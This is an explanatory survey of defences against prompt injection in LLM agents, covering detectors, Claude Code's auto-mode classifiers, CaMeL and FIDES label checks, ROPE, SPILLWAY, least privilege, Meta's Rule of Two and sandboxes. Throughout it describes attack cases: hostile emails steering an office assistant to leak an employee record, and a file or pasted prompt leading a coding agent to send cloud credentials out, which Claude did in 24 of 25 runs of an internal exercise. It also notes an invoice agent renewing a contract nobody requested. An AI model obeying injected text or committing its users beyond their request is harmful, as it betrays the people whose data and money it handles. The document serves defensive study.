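He and colleagues also excluded 62 of 944 attack cases before testing. In these, the attacker wanted only to change the agent's written answer, or the user had let the document decide what to do, for instance by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an outsider could edit. An email that falsely states a new bank account for an invoice would probably also get through, because the rewriting preserves facts. The detector is more likely to block a legitimate call in a long task, since every call has to pass the test.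 On travel-booking tasks with up to 18 calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the passage that led an agent to propose a tool call. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it is likely to need next. If it proposes an unexpected tool, ActGuard hides the most relevant passages one at a time and measures how much each affects the choice. If the tool was expected, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the source of the call's arguments, such as a recipient's address. A verifying model examines the passages, ActGuard masks any that the model confirms as malicious, and the agent tries again.

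AttriGuard blocks the call but leaves the hostile email in the agent's input, whereas ActGuard removes the offending passage. ActGuard's search for arguments also addresses attacks that change only an address or an account number. However, its verifier still has to recognise an injection by reading it, so it faces some of the same difficulty as a text classifier. By default, ActGuard measures influence using a small open model, which may react to a passage differently from the agent's own model.

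### Auto mode: screening both sides

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses detectors to screen both tool results and proposed tool calls. Its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in this mode.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning and passes the text along. Anthropic does not say in either post whether this probe uses activations or text.

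The second detector is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that judges proposed tool calls. It does not check read-only tools or edits inside the user's project. For other calls, it receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a tool result therefore cannot reach it directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use explanations to persuade it to approve a call. For the office assistant, it would receive a request for a summary and a call that sends an employee's record to an outside address, and it could reject the call without processing the email.

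Because of the base-rate problem, the classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second stage reasons at length about only the flagged calls, and it cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. However, it also raised the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data from 1.8% to 5.7%. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

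Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to hiding tool results from the classifier. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot distinguish a number found through a legitimate search from one the agent made up. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

### When two failure rates multiply

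Anthropic argues that an attacker must evade the probe and then steer the agent into a call that the classifier "independently judges" to be safe and in line with the user's intent. It concludes that defeating both is significantly harder than defeating either alone. That is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on whether the two detectors miss the same attacks:

```
P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)
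```

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the classifier is no more likely to miss attacks that the probe misses than to miss other attacks.

Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each of two detectors misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are well written and fit the user's task, and each detector misses 80% of those. If the detectors fail independently within each group, 6.4% of all attacks get past both (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8²). Each detector misses 9.8% of attacks overall, so multiplying their overall miss rates would give just under 1%. That estimate is too low because the same attacks are hard for both detectors. An attacker who learned this and sent only the well-written kind would get past both 64% of the time.

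Auto mode removes one reason both detectors might miss the same attack, since the injected text that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier. But both can still miss an injection that asks for something close to the user's own task, because the text can resemble ordinary prose and the resulting call can seem reasonable. AttriGuard's remaining failures were of this kind. Measuring the combined protection would require running the same attacks through both detectors and counting those that pass both, but neither of Anthropic's posts gives that count. An outside test commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful injections with auto mode on. However, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack in August 2026, tested on small samples.

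### Recognising a lie

Objections to detectors are almost as old as prompt injection. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, rejected proposals to classify incoming text and outgoing answers. In March 2026, OpenAI argued more specifically that filters on incoming text usually miss a fully developed injection, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The hostile email, for example, states that assistants have clearance to look up an employee's record, and nothing in its wording shows whether that is true.

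*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested how well two versions of Prompt Guard could separate the emails in 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed in one email that someone had already authorised the assistant to act and made an ordinary request in the other. The first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and the second 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

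This is a somewhat unfair test of Prompt Guard, which Meta did not build to check claims of authority. But it supports OpenAI's point about context, because a detector that receives only the email cannot determine what the user has authorised.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue more generally that an agent cannot avoid both kinds of error when a legitimate request and an attack look identical to it. For example, an email may report a refund approval that a manager really gave or one that an attacker invented. If the agent cannot distinguish the two cases, it must issue the refund with the same probability, `p`, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability `p`, and the agent withholds the legitimate refund with probability 1 − `p`, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Reading the email more carefully cannot help, but new evidence can, such as a cryptographic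 signature, a company record or an answer from the user. The proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment, since that depends on what the agent can verify.

Screening the proposed call avoids some of this difficulty. The employee asked for a summary, so sending a record falls outside the request whether or not the email is truthful. OpenAI's own alternative, Safe Url, similarly detects when ChatGPT is about to transmit information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. It has to establish where the data is going, which is easier than establishing whether an email is honest. Neither approach resolves the case where the user did ask for a payment but the attacker supplied the account number.

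Text classifiers remain useful against crude injections, which make up most of those found online. They also add little delay, and in He and colleagues' tests Prompt Guard added none. But a classifier's failure to flag an email is weak evidence that the email is safe to act on.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on one type of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Their theorem, published in April, concerns three objects:

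- `X` is the space of possible prompts. The theorem assumes that it is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, and that any two different prompts have some distance between them (in technical terms, a Hausdorff space).
- `f(x)` measures how unsafe the model's response to prompt `x` is, and changes continuously with `x`. A prompt is safe if `f(x) < τ`, where `τ` is a chosen threshold. Some prompts must be safe and some must lie above the threshold.
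- `D(x)` is the prompt that the wrapper passes to the model in place of `x`.

No wrapper `D` can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once. A continuous wrapper gives similar prompts similar rewrites, a utility-preserving wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged (`D(x) = x`), and a complete wrapper ensures that `f(D(x)) < τ` for every prompt.

For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with `f(x) = x` and `τ = 0.5`. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged and, because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The score at 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof uses the same argument. A continuous wrapper must leave prompts at the edge of the safe region unchanged, and this edge exists because the space is connected.

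The failure occurs exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues prove that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through, but only if the unsafe score rises steeply enough compared with the wrapper's ability to reduce it. Real prompts are also sequences of separate tokens and do not form a connected space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must map at least two different prompts to the same one. This is little problem for a filter, because filters are meant to discard hostile text.

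The main theorem does not cover blocking detectors, because they are discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, output filters and human review, so the theorem does not apply to Prompt Shields in blocking mode or to auto mode's classifier. In the example, a wrapper that replaces every prompt at or above 0.5 with 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but it succeeds only because it has the exact score of every prompt. A real detector has to estimate that score, often from text that would read the same whether or not the writer was honest.

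## System designs that stop untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

Training and detectors make it less likely that a hostile email will fool the office assistant. Other defences are built on the assumption that some email eventually will, and use ordinary software to limit what it can achieve. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This makes the assistant less flexible, because people often want it to act on what it reads.

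### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the employee's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is conventional software, passes material between them. A request to summarise the morning's mail would run like this:

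1. The privileged model asks for today's emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the employee's screen.

The privileged model handles only the names of the variables. The hostile email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model that reads it cannot search files or send mail. As the one exception to this separation, Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass back a choice from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

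Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and worse to use than an ordinary assistant. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a security flaw in it. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the address, then calls the email tool with the result. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan runs as intended.

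### CaMeL: a program with a record of where each value came from

The same researchers built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to fix this weakness. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, from the user's request alone. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a provenance label to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, this label records the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

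Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to send the reorganisation timetable to whoever requested it in this morning's mail. The program might be:

```
1  emails  = read_inbox(day="today")
2  address = ask_quarantined_model(
                 "Who asked for the reorganisation timetable?",
                 emails, output=EmailAddress)
3  file    = search_files("reorganisation timetable")
4  send_email(to=address, subject="Timetable", attachment=file)
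```

**Line 1** only reads emails, so the policy allows it. The interpreter stores the dozen emails and labels each with its sender and permitted readers. The hostile email is now in `emails`, but the privileged model has already finished writing the program, so nothing in the email can add a line to it.

**Line 2** passes the emails to the quarantined model, and the interpreter accepts only an email address in return. The interpreter also copies the label of `emails` onto `address`, so even if the hostile email makes the model return the attacker's address, the record still shows that the address came from text outsiders wrote.

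**Line 3** uses a search term from the program itself. The returned file has its own label, which might list the company's staff as its permitted readers.

**Line 4** triggers the policy for sending email. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, `address` fails the check, and the interpreter can block the call or ask the employee to approve it.

An address from a colleague's genuine request would carry the same kind of label. The policy can allow the address if it is on a list of known contacts. Otherwise the employee has to approve it, and the protection depends on the employee noticing a wrong address. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the program would have contained no file search or call to the email tool, so the hostile email's instruction to send somebody's record could not have run.

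### How labels combine and when a call may run

Microsoft's FIDES applies the same idea and states its rules formally. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as two implementations of Willison's pattern. Both use information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security that labels data and tracks the labels as programs combine it. In the version of the rules that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use for their policies, a label is a pair `(i, R)`:

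- `i` is the integrity of the data, either `T` (trusted) or `U` (untrusted, because an outsider could have influenced it).
- `R` is the set of people allowed to read the data.

When a program or a model combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written `⊔`:

```
(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)
where i = T if i₁ = i₂ = T, and i = U otherwise
```

Data combined from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. A model's answer takes the join of the labels on everything in its input, since nobody can reliably determine which parts of the input influenced it.

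Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to have them yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply written after reading both emails may be read only by someone allowed to read both, which is only Alex, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking Alex.

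FIDES checks two conditions before a call. Let `f` be the model's choice of tool, `a₁ … aₙ` the arguments, and `C` the set of people who would receive the data:

```
Integrity:        i(f) = T and i(aₖ) = T for every argument aₖ
Confidentiality:  C ⊆ R(aₖ) for every argument aₖ that the call sends out
```

The integrity condition, if applied strictly, would prevent the assistant from sending anyone a summary of an outsider's email, because the summary is untrusted. FIDES can therefore use a looser policy for messages, which requires the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allows an untrusted body.

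The employee asks the assistant to summarise Priya's budget email and send the summary to Marco, whom Priya had copied in. The planning model has received only the request, which counts as trusted and public, so its choices of the email tool and of Marco as recipient are both labelled `T`. The summary, which forms the body of the new email, is labelled `(U, {employee, Priya, Marco})`. The looser policy permits the call because it exempts the body from the integrity condition and Marco is among the summary's permitted readers.

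Suppose an assistant has read the hostile email directly, has looked up the employee record and proposes to send that record to the attacker. The email's label is `(U, {employee, attacker})` and the record's is `(T, {employee, HR})`. Their join, `(U, {employee})`, becomes the label of the whole proposed call. The call fails both conditions because the choice of tool is untrusted and the attacker is not a permitted reader. The check doesn't examine the email's wording, so a more persuasive email would not change the result.

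A policy can also require only the integrity condition when data leaves. If the employee explicitly asks the assistant to send a confidential record to an outside lawyer, and nothing untrusted has influenced the call, the software can treat the disclosure as intentional.

### Keeping the planner's input clean

An ordinary agent that applied these rules would be unable to use most of its tools once it read an outside email. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would worsen the label of the planning model's input. It leaves harmless parts of the result visible, such as a date that outsiders cannot alter.

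Some tasks depend on the content of the hidden text. If the employee asks the assistant to add any meeting requested this morning to the calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether there is one. FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no and shows the planner only that answer. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable, unread, to the calendar tool. An attacker can make the assistant add a false meeting, but cannot use a yes-or-no answer to send the planner other instructions.

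Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

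One fixed type of attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and never with them. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The perfect score needs qualifying because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data has no list of attacks to work from. The score also excludes attacks that only changed some text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything, and actions that the researchers' policies allowed.

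### False content, side channels and bad policies

Label checks control where data can go and what it can influence, but they do not ensure that the data is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the employee would then receive through a permitted sequence of calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output and trust in the user's initial prompt among CaMeL's gaps. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, the system treats that text as having the employee's authority.

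Secrets can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose a program fetches a page from an outside website only if an employee's record shows a pay rise. The request contains nothing from the record, but whoever runs the website can learn about the pay rise from receiving it. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents secrets from being copied directly into public channels but does not prevent this indirect leak. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

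CaMeL's strict mode, as *PolicySniff* (2026) describes it, also applies a condition's label to the actions that depend on it. This addresses leaks through conditional requests and through errors that change what the program does next. CaMeL's interpreter also denies programs access to a clock, which removes the timing leak that its developers had described. *PolicySniff* studies a channel outside the interpreter, in which an observer who shares a graphics processor with the model measures their own computations to infer which security policy is in force.

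The rules also depend on the quality of the labels and policies that people write. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that users may start to approve every request if they receive too many. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that overcautious labelling can lead to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

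Labels can disappear when one agent delegates to another. If a CaMeL agent extracts a phrase from an email and includes it in a written instruction to a second agent, that agent may treat the whole instruction as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses this by passing such values in separate variables that keep their labels.

### Six patterns for narrower jobs

Few products need a design this complex. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so they recommend building agents for limited tasks. They describe six design patterns for such agents, including Willison's and CaMeL's.

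| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Any task in which the model has to use what a tool returns |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before untrusted text arrives | Changing the plan midway. Outsiders can still alter the contents of a message that the plan sends |
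| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Free-form comparison between documents. A document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual model | A planner with tools handles untrusted text only through named variables | Planning around the text itself. The values in the variables may be false |
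| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance. The contents of messages remain open to manipulation |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt after turning it into a database query or similar action | Details of the original request that the final answer might have needed |

Map-reduce suits an assistant that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but the file cannot make the assistant open other files or change the recipient.

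Context-minimisation protects against hostile text in the user's own prompt, which is mostly trusted in the other patterns. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The software turns the customer's message into a search for current offers, then deletes the message before the model writes the quotation.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute patterns for an assistant that handles email and a calendar. All three work poorly when the right next step depends on the contents of an email.

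### ROPE: checking the source of the values that matter

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark on which agents have to revise their plans as they read. This result comes from the developers of a competing system, but it is consistent with CaMeL's design, since its program is complete before the agent has read anything.

ROPE lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps. It checks only the sensitive arguments of calls that change something or send data out, such as a payment's recipient or an email's destination. It works in four stages:

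1. Before deployment, a language model lists every sensitive argument and assigns each a default rule for where its value may come from. The developers review this list and fix it.
2. For each task, a second language model, the router, reads the user's request and trusted account details. It identifies any people or sources that the user named and adjusts the rules to fit. It never reads tool results.
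3. While the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of each text, using information such as an email's authenticated sender and ignoring any claims in the text.
4. Before a sensitive call, ordinary code checks that each restricted value appears in an accepted source. The whole value has to match, so an address cannot pass because it forms part of a longer trusted one.

A rule may require a value to come from the user's request, from an authenticated source named in the request, or from protected records such as the user's past orders. The router can also fix an argument to one value. Free text, such as the body of an email, is usually unrestricted.

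Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to send Priya the timetable she requested. The router identifies Priya as a named source, so ROPE accepts an address that appears in an email from her authenticated account. An attacker can pretend to be Priya in an email, but the mail system's record of the sender shows that it didn't come from her account. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the timetable to "whoever requested it", the request would have no named source, and ROPE would block an address found only in the mail.

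Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach an argument that has a source rule, however the attack is worded. The proof depends on three conditions: the platform must report origins correctly, the protected records must contain no values from outsiders, and every argument that could do harm must have a source rule. The proof does not guarantee that the agent chooses the right value among the accepted ones. If the request names both Priya and Marco, for example, an injection might still cause the agent to send Priya's document to Marco.

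With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no attack under way, ROPE completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent. Three other system-level defences, DRIFT, PFI and Progent, completed 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7%. A fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against ROPE and 49.6% without a defence. Results on three other models were similar, with 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeding.

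Ma and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise each injection over six rounds. This had a negligible effect on ROPE, but raised the success rate of attacks on DRIFT with the Qwen3-235B model from 7.1% to 28.5%. Six rounds is a short search compared with the 800 attempts that Chen and colleagues allowed against their trained models, but the proof gives some reason to expect that a longer search would not defeat the source rules themselves.

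Much of ROPE's performance comes from its router, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the attack success rate rose to 5.8% because Gemini relaxed the default rules too often. A developer can prevent this by allowing the router only to tighten rules. No attack then succeeded with any of the four routers tested, but the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of harmless tasks with the three cheaper ones.

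### What ROPE blocks and what it lets through

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The account number appears only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written, so it blocks the payment. It would block an attacker's account number for the same reason. This is the dilemma that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described for refunds, and ROPE resolves it by refusing. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 harmless tasks that failed. In 83 of those tasks, the legitimate value came only from untrusted text.

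The fixed attack also succeeded 51 times against ROPE across the two benchmarks and all the models. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate destination. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by untrusted text.

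### SPILLWAY: reading destinations from typed fields

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) works without a router. Tools usually return data in fields with declared types, so an email's sender arrives separately from its body. SPILLWAY collects the addresses, account names and similar identities that appear in such fields. It allows a call if the user named the destination, or if a read-only tool returned the destination in one of these fields and the same destination does not also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover destinations that the user described indirectly.

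Two further parts recover some utility. A sanitiser uses fixed rules to remove passages that resemble instructions before the agent reads them. A small language model can then reconsider some blocked calls, but never one whose destination appeared in a removed passage. This restriction matters because, without the sanitiser, the model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

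On AgentDojo, averaged over three small models and four sets of tasks, agents with SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 54.0% for undefended agents. The benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target with SPILLWAY, but succeeded in 30.5% of cases without a defence. Agents with ROPE completed 39.5% of harmless tasks, and 0.5% of attacks succeeded, but in this comparison each agent's own model served as its router.

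Lim and colleagues also ran ROPE with its original Opus 4.8 router, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. On AgentDyn, SPILLWAY completed 44.8% of tasks under attack and ROPE completed 38.5%. No attack redirected SPILLWAY. Attacks redirected ROPE about 1.8% of the time, averaged over the three sets of AgentDyn tasks, which is several times the rate that Ma and colleagues had measured.

These results may overstate SPILLWAY's performance. Its sanitiser has a rule for the exact template of the benchmark's standard attack, which probably helps the agent complete more tasks under that attack. The rule cannot account for all of the security, because in a separate test on Qwen3 8B the destination check still stopped every attack without the sanitiser. Against recorded attacks from PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, SPILLWAY let through 0.6% of attacks and the agent completed 26.3%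 of tasks. SPILLWAY's measure of success also leaves out harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient.

SPILLWAY has a weakness when it protects an assistant that reads email. An attacker who writes from a real account appears in the "sender" field, so SPILLWAY collects the attacker's address as an identity. SPILLWAY's formal guarantee excludes this case. Lim and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack had worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, but a single attack is little evidence. ROPE handles the problem more directly, because it counts an authenticated sender as a source only if the user named that sender.

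*APEX* (2026) returns to fixing permissions in advance, but leaves the order of the agent's steps open. It turns the user's request into a contract that specifies which actions are allowed and how the agent may obtain each value. It also replaces some untrusted values with unique markers that no legitimate step should use. If a marker appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used something outside the contract. Attacks succeeded in 0% of cases on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. APEX does not cover harm that the user's request permits, such as a reply based on an email thread whose contents the attacker controls.

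### Use in commercial products

Some of these designs have reached products, mostly in experimental form. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a public bug report with a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent may read the file, but the software then labels the agent's input as private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. Developers can choose whether a blocked call goes to a person for approval.

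If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the release treats them as trusted and public, which is a risky default. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled results should count as untrusted instead. Once an untrusted report enters the agent's input, the rest of the run stays labelled untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, its code-hosting subsidiary, to add experimental label checks to the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI, though they do not yet cover every tool. GitHub's MCP server can label its results, marking material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. If an employee copied a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server would then label it as trusted.

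Google Cloud uses a related design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The platform checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and against rules written in plain language. Such rules are easier to write than code, but software has to interpret them, so checking them may be less certain than comparing labels. CaMeL was still an academic prototype when *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposed changes to prepare it for use in companies.

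## Permissions, sandboxes, approval prompts and third-party tools

CaMeL and FIDES evaluate a tool call based on where its data came from. A company can also limit in advance which calls an agent can make. If the office assistant has no access to personnel files, the hostile email cannot make it send an employee's record, even if the model obeys the email and every detector misses it. These limits also contain the damage when an agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

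### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It is easy to violate with agents because the quickest way to connect an assistant to an employee's mailbox is to give it the employee's login.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that the logs show whether an employee or the agent took an action. When an employee asks an agent for a summary, for example, the software creates a token that records who asked, which agent is working and what the task allows. It exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one service and a narrow set of actions. The credentials stay out of the model's input, so an injection cannot make the model repeat them, and anyone who stole one by another route could use it only briefly.

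For the request to summarise the morning's mail, the difference might look like this:

| Tool | With the employee's login | With least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Read, move and delete any message | Read today's messages for the next ten minutes |
| Search files | Open everything the employee can open | No access |
| Fetch web page | Request any address | No access |
| Send email | Write to anyone | No access |

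With the narrow permissions, the assistant could neither open the employee's record nor send it. If the employee then asked it to answer an email, the software would have to grant another permission. OpenAI advises making such grants temporary instead of permanently widening the agent's access.

Limits work best when the system they protect enforces them. A payment service that refuses transfers above £500 will do so whatever the agent has read, whereas an injection can override a limit that is only written in the system prompt. A spending limit won't stop every unauthorised action, though. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company therefore needs a separate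 rule that refers new commitments to a person.

Permissions also have to be safe in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send outside email can leak the records, even if each permission seemed reasonable when someone approved it. If something goes wrong, stopping the agent may not be enough, because a credential it has already passed to another service may keep working until someone revokes it.

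### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these considerations into a simple test. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, as well as sending data out. The office assistant has all three properties, so its developer has to remove or restrict one.

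| Properties kept | Change to the office assistant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It cannot summarise outsiders' mail, and a trusted colleague may forward a hostile message |
| A and C | It works in a test environment without real mail or files | It is no longer much use as an office assistant |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Security may depend on that person's attention |

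An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web might still distort the agent's answer, but could no longer make the agent send the internal data anywhere.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that keeping A and B may require human interaction, which shifts the burden to users. Meta concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that approval is poorly suited to agents that run in the background.

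The diagram accompanying the rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe". That overstates Meta's own description of the rule, which is intended only to avoid the most serious consequences of injection. An assistant with A and B could still show the employee a false bank account number, and the employee might send money to it. Meta excludes such misinformation and the agent's own errors from the rule's scope, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is a good way to find a dangerous design early, but an agent that passes still needs other defences.

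### How a coding agent's sandbox works

Permissions on individual tools offer limited protection with a coding agent, because one of its tools runs commands and a command can do almost anything. Developers therefore run those commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the commands can reach.

Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on the developer's own computer, is a well-documented case. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains a hidden instruction to upload the developer's cloud credentials. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* and later posts describe it, the sandbox works as follows:

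1. Claude Code starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux.
2. The command can change files in the project folder but nowhere else. By default it can still read files outside the folder, including the credentials.
3. The same restrictions apply to every script or program that the command starts, so it cannot escape by launching something else.
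4. The command has no direct network connection. Its traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each destination with an allowlist of approved addresses.
5. If the command tries to go beyond these limits, Claude Code notifies the developer, who can permit or refuse it.

In this example the command reads the credentials, but the upload fails at step 4 because the attacker's server is not on the list. A developer who also blocked access to the credentials file would have a second barrier.

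The sandbox makes the agent more convenient as well as safer, because commands that stay inside it need no approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts. It also describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine-looking steps, an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only network and file restrictions would have stopped the theft.

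Claude Code's sandbox has a weakness in step 5, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command. A persuasive injection or a tired developer can get that process to make an exception. Anthropic chose a stricter design for Cowork, its agent for general office work, whose users are less likely to understand the commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach only the folders the user connects, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Cowork edit files but not delete them.

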